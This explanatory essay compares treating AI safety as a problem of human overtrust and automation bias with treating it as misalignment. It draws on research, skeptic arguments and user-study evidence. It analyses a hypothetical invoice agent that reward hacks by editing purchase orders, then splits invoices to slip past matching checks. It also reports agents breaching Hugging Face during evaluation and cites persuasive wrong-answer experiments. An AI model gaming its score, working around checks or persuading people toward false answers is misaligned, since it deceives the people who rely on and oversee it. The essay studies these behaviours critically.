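# Overtrust and Automation Bias as an AI Safety Agenda

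## What does it mean to treat AI safety as a problem of overtrust?

Treating AI safety as a problem of overtrust means viewing AI systems as tools that sometimes get things wrong, and expecting most of the harm to come from people relying on wrong outputs. Others who work on AI safety expect most of the harm to come from systems that end up pursuing outcomes nobody intended and are good at bringing them about. If overtrust is the main problem, the job is to make the tools more reliable, check their outputs, limit them to what they have shown they can do, and hold someone responsible when they fail.

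The vocabulary of the error account predates today's AI and comes from human factors research, the field that studies how people work with machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that field, begins with accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In both accidents, a machine with no goals of its own failed, and the people who could have stepped in did not.

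The goal account has its own literature, and researchers who take it seriously usually treat it separately from ordinary error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, classes reliability problems and loss of control as "risks from malfunctions" but covers them in separate chapters. Loss of control means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

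*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm the developer didn't intend. In the paper's example, an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes such harm, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny despite having the information that they are false. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, whereas the paper describes a misaligned AI as an adversary.

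Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper because they think that standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and that mistakes are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rank the dangers the other way round. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the essay that did most to set out the skeptical position, they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

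The two sides largely agree on what the two kinds of failure are and how to treat errors, but they disagree about which kind deserves most of the effort. Part of the disagreement is about the scale of harm. Shah and colleagues count a harm as severe only if it significantly damages humanity, and a fatal software error at a hospital falls far short of that. Overtrust could in principle cause harm on that scale too. Bengio and colleagues mention a "passive" loss of control, in which societies rely on AI for so many decisions that humans gradually lose control without any system working against them.

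### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives a few hundred supplier invoices a week and uses an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, to pay them. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and the delivery record, and prepares a payment. A clerk sees each prepared payment on a screen and must approve it before it goes to the bank. Requiring a person to approve every action is called having a human in the loop.

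One day a supplier sends a reminder for an invoice that the company paid two weeks earlier. The reminder has a new document number, so the agent processes it as a new invoice, and a second payment of €8,400 appears on the clerk's screen with a green tick beside it. The clerk approves it, although the payment history, one click away, would show the first payment.

We can explain this without referring to the agent's goals. The company lost its money only because two things went wrong: the agent misclassified a document, as a new employee might, and the clerk gave approval.

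### Overtrust and its opposite

Overtrust is relying on a system more than its actual performance warrants. Lee and See define it as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and they distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A clerk in an accounts department may think poorly of an AI agent and still approve everything because there are 300 payments to get through before lunch. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats overreliance as a behaviour, usually unintentional, rather than a feeling. The behaviour matters for safety because the bank sends the payments the clerk approves, regardless of the clerk's opinion of the agent.

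Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available information contradicts it, as the payment history did. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice, as in the double payment. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, half a shipment never arrives and the delivery record shows it, but the agent does not flag it, the clerk never opens the record, and the company pays in full.

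Errors of commission can be extreme. Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which involved no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The people in charge had substantial evidence against the system's figures but chose to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

Omissions are harder to study because researchers have to detect what someone did not do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, could measure only errors of commission because participants had no chance to correct information before they saw the system's advice.

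People are also prone to automation complacency, which means they monitor a system less because it usually works. Unlike a biased clerk, who sees the contradiction and still goes with the machine, a complacent clerk misses it because they aren't looking. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper gave the field much of its terminology, call overreliance in general "misuse" and list both monitoring failures and biased decisions among its results. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises later work that explains complacency by the fact that people give less attention to whatever a machine is handling. Knowing that a system needs monitoring does little to prevent complacency. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, Jon McNeill, then the company's president, tried the system and reported driving past exits while absorbed in emails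 and calls. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, McNeill added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use".

Making an AI agent more reliable also makes the person who checks it more complacent. A clerk who catches an error every morning has a reason to keep looking, but one who has seen a single error in six months has very little reason to, and may miss a serious error when it comes. An engineer who measures only the agent will therefore overestimate how safe the agent and the clerk are together.

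The opposite fault is distrust of a good system. Lee and See describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Human factors researchers call this disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false alarms as a frequent cause. Continuing to prefer one's own judgment after seeing evidence that an algorithm does better is usually called algorithm aversion, which *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places at the opposite end of a scale from automation bias. In the invoice example, distrust after the double payment might lead the clerk to recalculate every invoice by hand and hold back correct ones. The company would then owe suppliers late fees and pay for both the agent and the labour it was supposed to save.

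For that reason, the goal is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how well the system performs on the task at hand, and telling people to trust AI less is poor advice. Lee and See break this idea into parts, two of which show why it is difficult. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a software update doubles the agent's error rate and the clerk's checking barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. Suppose the agent almost never fails on repeat orders but fails one time in ten on credit notes, which suppliers issue to give money back. A clerk with one general opinion of the agent will check the repeat orders too much and the credit notes too little, even if that opinion is sensible on average.

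AI systems can also overtrust. *Trusting the Tool* applies the same concepts to language models that use other software, and tests whether a model relies too heavily on a tool's report that code is safe. The invoice agent could make the same kind of error with an out-of-date supplier database, and the clerk would then be trusting an agent that relied too heavily on that database.

### The same agent, and a score

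Suppose instead that the agent's developers trained it on a score that gives one point for every invoice that matches its purchase order and is paid on time. The agent also has permission to edit purchase orders, because orders sometimes change. An invoice arrives for €9,100 against an order for €8,400. The company would want the agent to hold the payment and query the supplier, but the agent changes the order to €9,100. The documents now match, the payment goes out on time and the score goes up.

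This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Simpler systems have long done this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a boat-racing agent that learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish line.

To the clerk, both failures look the same: a wrong payment with a green tick. When the agent mistook a reminder for an invoice, the clerk could have found the error by checking the payment history, which the agent hadn't changed, but when the agent edits the order to match the invoice, comparing the two won't reveal the problem. The two failures may also change differently as models improve. A better model should misread fewer reminders, whereas Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely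 to find and exploit behaviours that training rewards by mistake.

The edited purchase order is misalignment on the usual definitions. Misalignment means that a system acts against the intent of its developer or user without anyone having meant it to. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from an accident because the system works as designed, but the design fails to capture what people wanted. Shah and colleagues would ask whether the agent knew, but they use "know" so broadly that a bias picked up in training counts. None of these definitions requires the agent to be plotting. Someone who holds the error account can fairly attribute the episode to a badly chosen score and a careless permission, both of which an engineer can fix quickly.

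The agent's behavior after Friday is more informative. If the company removes the agent's permission to edit orders and mismatched invoices then pile up in a queue, the agent had been using a loophole that is now closed. If the agent instead starts splitting large invoices into pieces too small for the matching rule to apply, the company has a goal-directed failure, in which the system steers toward an unintended outcome and works around obstacles to it. Closing loopholes one at a time is much less effective against this kind of failure.

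### The four parts of the program

The overtrust program has four parts. Reliability engineering measures how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and adds safeguards such as an automatic stop when payments exceed a set limit. Human verification means that a person checks an output before it takes effect, with the time, information and authority to disagree with it. Matching deployment to demonstrated performance means that an agent may pay €200 invoices alone only after a good record under supervision, and €200,000 invoices much later or never. Liability makes the companies that build or use a system pay for the harm it does, which gives them a reason to take care.

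The program has no founding document, and few people hold all of it with equal conviction. Much of it appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, reversible actions and giving a system only the access its task requires. Several of their ideas come from system safety, the engineering discipline that prevents accidents by analysing and constraining a whole system, including its people and organisations. They put the main responsibility for accidents on developers and on deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. They are less enthusiastic about liability. They consider it better suited to AI than trying to assess risk in advance, but it suffers from uncertainty about what caused a harm and may discourage useful development. All of this rests on the premise, stated outright in Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as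 normal technology* (2025), that risks materialise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so deployment is the place to intervene.

Alignment researchers would recognise most of the list. For AI mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable models, staged deployment, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and "shields" that verify an action's safety before it takes effect. Researchers who study overtrust do not believe that a human in the loop is enough. Kahn and colleagues conclude from their cases in cars, aircraft and missile defence that having a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents.

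### Who counts as a skeptic

Defenders of this program are often called "AI skeptics", a label that fits many of them badly because it usually suggests someone who thinks the technology does not work. In this dispute, a skeptic is someone who doubts that misaligned goals are the main source of AI danger, whatever they think of AI's capabilities.

Narayanan is the clearest example of this mismatch. He co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and the Fortune profile *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026) introduces him as a man who has spent years debunking Silicon Valley's grandest claims. Yet in a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, he told the audience "We're not AI skeptics" and compared the technology's scale to that of the industrial revolution.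 He does not dismiss alignment either. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) proposes a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment but centres on society's resilience to shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has a chapter on loss of control.

Other critics hold very different views. The linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), denies that "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies and traces the term to marketing. Watters (2026), in the talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's framing. The journalist Casey Newton divided the debate into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and bad. Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton had misjudged both who the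 skeptics are and what they believe.

Newton's scheme also has no place for someone who thinks AI is real, powerful and dangerous mainly because it makes errors and people rely on it when they shouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor more precisely describe the group that formed in 2024 around the fight over California's AI safety bill as "skeptical of catastrophic risks". People can hold this doubt however capable AI becomes. Even if an agent can handle every invoice format in Europe, we can't tell from that capability alone whether its remaining failures will resemble the misread reminder or the edited purchase order.

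## Why do skeptics expect errors rather than misaligned goals?

People who expect AI to do harm by making errors usually hold one of two doubts, and often both. Capability skepticism is doubt that AI systems can do what their makers advertise. Goal skepticism is doubt that a system, however capable, will pursue outcomes nobody intended and persist when people get in its way. The two are easy to confuse while systems are weak, because a system that cannot carry out any plan cannot carry out a bad one. Once systems become capable, the first doubt no longer holds, but a person can still hold the second.

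Skeptics' arguments lean on these doubts in different proportions, so the progress of 2026 has damaged some of the arguments far more than others.

### Doubts about whether AI works

Many AI products on the market do not work, and Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who write about the dangers of AI tend to forget this. They call this oversight the functionality assumption and find it in ethics guidelines, fairness research and fears of losing control of an intelligent machine. In their view, worrying about badly chosen objectives assumes that the industry can get its systems to carry out any objective it states clearly. They therefore call concerns about loss of control "extremely premature" and want policy to begin by asking whether a product functions.

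"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. In each case, between 2012 and 2021, a technology sold as AI or as data-driven failed and caused harm. The paper sorts the failures into four groups: impossible tasks (such as inferring criminality from a face), engineering mistakes, failures that appear only after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

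Michigan's MIDAS algorithm wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. In Britain, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find international students who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results but started cancelling visas anyway. Of the 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won.

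Overtrust is as common in these cases as bad engineering. When people in Idaho appealed after a faulty formula cut their disability assistance, the officials reviewing the appeals felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's result.

Another case, a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic, shows how an error can stay hidden until deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. The tool looked accurate in testing because it was partly relying on the doctor's own conclusion. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

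So broken systems do serious harm, and goals aren't needed to explain it. But Raji and colleagues kept only cases in which the technology had failed, so readers can't use their collection to compare how common errors and misalignment are. The collection also stops in 2021, before companies deployed anything like today's agents.

The step from "many products are broken" to "fears about control are premature" is weaker. Alignment researchers worry largely that developers can't reliably give a system the objective they want, not just that developers will choose a bad one, and this inability is a functionality failure too. In 2022, systems that failed this way were usually incompetent in general, so they did something useless. If developers still can't get a system that is good at planning and coding to pursue what they asked for, it may competently do something else. Calling fears about control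 premature was a claim about timing, and it largely no longer holds.

The demand that companies show their products work does not depend on timing, and others have made it too. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), on how the United States could curb AI sold for impossible tasks, recommends that regulators focus on whether systems work. It also warns campaigners against "criti-hype", criticism that relies on the industry's own inflated claims. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists product functionality among the risks from malfunctions and mentions overreliance and misleading advertising. Policymakers now find the problem harder to ignore than they did in 2022.

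In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2025) argues that AI agents fail because language models mimic the words people use when carrying out tasks but do not understand the tasks. A model has "no concept of what it means to delete a database", so whether it deletes one by mistake depends on what it happens to mimic. Agents also work in many steps, each of which is another chance for error. Marcus concludes that agents built on language models will be unreliable except perhaps in very narrow uses, and he seriously doubts that such models can ever provide the foundation agents need.

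If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. However, this calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. A coding agent can run its program and try again if it crashes, and Narayanan observes that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be verified.

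Marcus published this verdict around the start of August 2025. He had predicted on January 1 that companies would hype agents all year and that agents would be far from reliable. As evidence, he cited a Carnegie Mellon benchmark on which agents failed 70% of the time on some tasks, and a bookkeeping test on a year of real account data, in which errors compounded.

This was a good forecast for 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Coding had useful agents by then, but nothing equivalent appeared for other kinds of work.

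It has done much worse as a forecast about the technology. Marcus's earlier post *AI agents hype versus reality redux* listed common sense and sound reasoning among the things an agent needs and generative AI lacks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's model Claude also found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Levent Alpöge, one of the company's mathematicians, who published it in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Even if Claude found the proof by mimicry, this shows that mimicry can produce sound reasoning, at least in mathematics.

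Skeptics who rate AI much more highly than Marcus have also underestimated it. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which people connect unrelated fields. Three months later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof uses a completely new construction.

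Only the reliability part of Marcus's argument still holds. In the same keynote, Narayanan reported that over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy had risen sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The mathematical results do not contradict this. A model that is often wrong can still prove a theorem because a proof checker rejects every wrong attempt, but the clerk who approves invoices has no such checker to catch a model's errors.

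The checker is also why the proofs reveal so little about goals. Lean accepts only valid proofs of the theorem it is given, so a model with strange aims would have had to submit a valid proof, just like a model without them. A difference in aims could show more easily in software, because a program can pass its tests without doing what its users wanted.

Even if Marcus is right about mimicry, failures may not look like innocent mistakes. Human writing is full of characters who want things, keep secrets and resist being replaced. A model that mimics them while it has access to email and a payment system could act as they would.

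### Doubts about whether AI has goals

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford, make a more philosophical argument. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), they call language models "plot extenders" because a model continues the story already under way in its context. They argue that the model can't notice that the story has become absurd, so it never takes responsibility for the plan as its own.

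Their case that "rogue AI" is a contradiction goes roughly like this:

1. People imagine a rogue AI as a general intelligence that follows an instruction so single-mindedly that it will use any means, including deception and blackmail.
2. General intelligence in the real world includes the ability to step back when events call a plan into question, and to ask whether the plan still makes sense.
3. A system with this ability would question a ruinous instruction, and a system without it is not generally intelligent.
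4. So nothing can be both a general intelligence and a mindless executor of commands.

Archer and Suhendra compare models with chess engines, which can beat any human but cannot recognize that a game is pointless. A chess engine works in a closed world, where someone has fixed the goal in advance. Models have a far wider range, but in Archer and Suhendra's view their world is also closed, and giving them a body, tools or the ability to learn from outcomes does not by itself change that. Archer and Suhendra therefore read the best-known incidents, including the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as evidence of the limits of AI's generality.

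This argument does not depend on AI being weak. Archer and Suhendra distinguish between treating a failure as a technical obstacle and asking whether the whole plan is coherent. One might object that a model can't prove the Riemann hypothesis without dropping many plans that weren't working. But the goal was fixed in advance, like checkmate, so the model had to find a proof without ever having to judge whether the theorem was worth proving. AI's mathematical results in 2026 therefore do little to change their position.

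This argument depends almost entirely on its definition of "general intelligence". Under that definition, a model that breaks into another company's servers while extending a plot isn't generally intelligent and shouldn't be called rogue, but it has still broken in. A system can fail in a goal-directed way without owning its goal or reflecting on it. A chess engine has no opinion about whether winning matters, yet it still counters every move its opponent makes to stop it. If models really can't tell when a plan has become absurd, they lack one of the things that might have made them stop.

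I also doubt the claim that a reflective system would reject disastrous plans. People can question what they are doing, and some still do terrible things.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead accept that a system could end up with a bad objective, but argue that it would not get far in pursuing it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the technical sense that we do not know whether the true risk is zero, but further observation or research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, and more measurements resolved the question. By contrast, a 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and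 further observation is unlikely to settle it.

On this definition, a speculative risk can still be large. "Speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty, and the natural response to that kind is to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that research can show whether the assumptions behind the catastrophic scenarios hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt those assumptions because of how organisations adopt technology. They consider the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that takes the goal of making paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources to make more. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and that a system that takes commands too literally would fail at that stage. If someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws or tries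 to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Over-literal systems would therefore never reach a position of power. Narayanan and Kapoor add that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period, which are especially prone to this fault, would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

This works well against a machine that is obviously stupid about what people mean. It works less well against the invoice agent that edits purchase orders. In a trial month when every invoice happens to match its order, that agent behaves perfectly. If the company judges the trial by the same score that the developers used in training, the agent will get top marks even in a month when it cheats. Early tests stop the failures that occur during the test and that the testers recognise as failures. (A system might also behave well on purpose while people are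 testing it, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an engineering problem.)

The argument also depends on organisations withholding power from a system until it has proved reliable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and evaluating a model. This is a serious concession because their original argument assumes that systems can fail safely in early tests, and an agent that can reach the internet during a test can do damage before it has passed.

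They still defend what they call the continuity hypothesis, and they think the incidents support it because the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces when their behaviour became public. That is a fair point, and it is roughly what the argument about early failure predicts. But an incident that an agent hid well would not be among the known cases, so the clumsiness of those cases is weaker evidence than it looks.

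As stated, this view depends very little on AI's limits. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if capabilities advance fast, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, objects that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if the technology is not normal.

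Their safety argument does rely on an assumption about AI capability, though. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that control is much more tractable if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Specifically, they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Mathematical proofs don't test either prediction. Cybersecurity is more relevant, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at it.

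Their confidence has dropped accordingly. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. A year later, they describe controlling AI agents as an unsolved problem and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace, given the right investment. In a footnote to the guide, they also grant that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it designs its own successors.

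### Overtrust when AI keeps improving

*Slopworld 2035*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to show that AI could destroy civilisation while being dumber than people. In its opening story, a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, announces it will replace 99% of the architects with chatbots, and lets a developer named Thom design an apartment block by talking to one. The pictures look wonderful, but the finished building has its basement in the wrong place, no boiler room and permanent black mould. Thom still makes a larger profit than usual because the design was so cheap, and the tenants have nowhere else to go.

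Other industries copy the method. Companies dismiss experts' objections as attempts to protect their jobs, and the few experts who remain spend their time patching the machines' mistakes. Eventually an official puts AI into the American nuclear warning system. The AI passes its benchmarks and performs well in more than a million hours of simulation, and an AI code checker finds no errors. A few months later it mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

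The danger in the story is overtrust, which a better system does not necessarily reduce. If a model becomes twice as good but its reputation becomes four times as good, people will rely on it for more tasks it can't do. The essay calls this risk "fairly independent" of whether AI shares our values, since a friendly system can also get people killed through incompetence, and its friendliness may make them less careful.

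People have already trusted AI too much in some cases. Lawyers have filed court documents containing material that ChatGPT made up. A murder case in Ohio fell apart because it relied on face recognition results that were marked on every page as inadmissible in court. The National Eating Disorders Association announced that a chatbot would replace its staff, and the chatbot then recommended weight loss to people with eating disorders. These are anecdotes, and the essay warns that a few news articles do not establish a huge problem.

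It also describes its scenario as very unlikely, but more likely than the usual stories of AI takeover. The full scenario would require better AI than existed at the time of writing, a much more receptive public and a group of oligarchs powerful enough to override the backlash. The backlash is the biggest obstacle because mouldy buildings and crashing planes are very visible. In the story, Vastum's allies have to control most of the media to keep people from drawing the obvious conclusion. Far less would have to go wrong to cause a smaller disaster in one hospital system or government department.

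Part of the essay is out of date. It cites models' poor results on the USA math olympiad as evidence that they are mediocre, and in its story AI makes only incremental progress outside areas with plentiful data. The argument about belief and performance doesn't depend on either point. It may even apply more strongly to a system whose abilities are brilliant but uneven, which Kapoor and Narayanan call "jaggedness". Someone who has watched a model prove a famous theorem has a much better excuse for trusting its advice on drainage than Thom had.

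The argument in *Slopworld 2035* doesn't show how often AI will turn out to be friendly. If even a well-meaning system can cause a disaster through incompetence, that is a good reason to guard against overtrust. But it has no bearing on whether a more competent system would pursue what its developers intended, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still think misalignment is the greater danger.

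## How strong is the evidence that people overtrust AI?

The evidence that people overtrust machines is older than today's AI systems. When Parasuraman and Riley wrote about misuse of automation in 1997, the research concerned machines such as autopilots and alarms. In flight-simulator experiments of that period, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave people an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants relied on it too much and made errors of both omission and commission. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises later reviews that found the same tendency in medical and military work.

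Those aids did one job and gave short messages, whereas a language model can advise on almost anything and give fluent arguments for its advice. The old findings therefore may not apply to it. The new findings are easy to misread because most experiments measure how often people follow advice that the researchers know to be wrong, which is not always a sign of overtrust. Someone who relies on an adviser that is right 95% of the time will also follow it in the other 5% of cases, and may still be trusting it the right amount.

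### Doctors and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting ChatGPT's advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

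Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave marks for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with error-free advice listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with flawed advice.

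These averages understate the effect of each error because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, it was about 28 points in those cases. Even so, the physicians resisted many of the errors. If they had all accepted every error, they would have put the right diagnosis first in only about 45% of cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse when an AI's suggestions were wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when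 it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The product was fictional, and few hospitals would keep a tool that got 30% of its scans wrong. So although the experiment shows how much a suggestion can sway an expert, we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in clinics.

### The same error from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information misleads people, so the trial in Pakistan may not show anything special about AI. A physician would presumably also do worse after hearing a colleague's mistaken opinion or reading a misprint in a textbook.

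To separate the two explanations, the trial would have needed a group that received the same flawed recommendations under a human colleague's name. If that group also lost 14 points, bad information in general would explain the loss. Only an additional loss under ChatGPT's name would show special deference to a machine. A group with no advice would also have helped, because the comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores. Part of the gap may therefore come from the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of flawed advice.

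Two experiments on identifying aircraft did include human advice as a control. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, and *What is Human in Judgment?* reports the same task with 236 West Point cadets. Participants had a few seconds to decide from a plane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the descriptions were otherwise identical.

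People did not generally prefer AI advice to human advice. In the nine-country sample, they changed more answers for a human than for an AI when the adviser had "extensive testing and training", but more for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. Cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem to be largely right, at least when the adviser gives only a recommendation.

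In conversation, AI can be more persuasive than people even when it isn't labeled as AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss tricky questions about physics, probability and logic by text message with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. Nobody told them which it was. Both GPT-5 and the human advisers had to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. When adviser and participant disagreed in their first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers.

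GPT-5's messages were typically about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. About half of the people with a human adviser thought their adviser was an AI, and this belief did not significantly affect whether they gave in. GPT-5 probably succeeded because it argued better, or at least at greater length, and not because people defer to machines.

Bad advice from an AI does the same harm whether people follow it because they trust the machine or because they find the argument convincing, but the remedy depends on the cause. If people are responding to the argument, reminding them that they are talking to a machine won't help much.

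### Trust without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran three other experiments, in which GPT-4.5 built up a record of being right or wrong. In the first, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. Participants in the second experiment never saw the correct answers, and the always-wrong assistant persuaded 89% of them, about as many as the always-right one (90%).

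Participants were unsure about those final questions. In the third experiment, they had answered the final question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, before the assistant argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 21% of participants gave up the right answer when the assistant had been wrong all along, compared with 67% when it had been right until then. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build up gradually, but it mostly started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

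The experiment's design made it easier for the assistant to mislead people. The researchers chose questions on which people do about as well as chance, told participants not to look anything up, and instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible. Participants got no feedback, so they had little reason to think that a fluent adviser was always wrong, and following it may have been a sensible mistake. It was still overtrust, even if participants weren't careless, because the assistant deserved no trust.

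People rarely get quick feedback outside a laboratory. A clerk who approves a double payment may hear about it weeks later or never. Even when people get feedback, they may not be able to tell why the assistant was wrong. Participants who could see that the assistant was repeatedly wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

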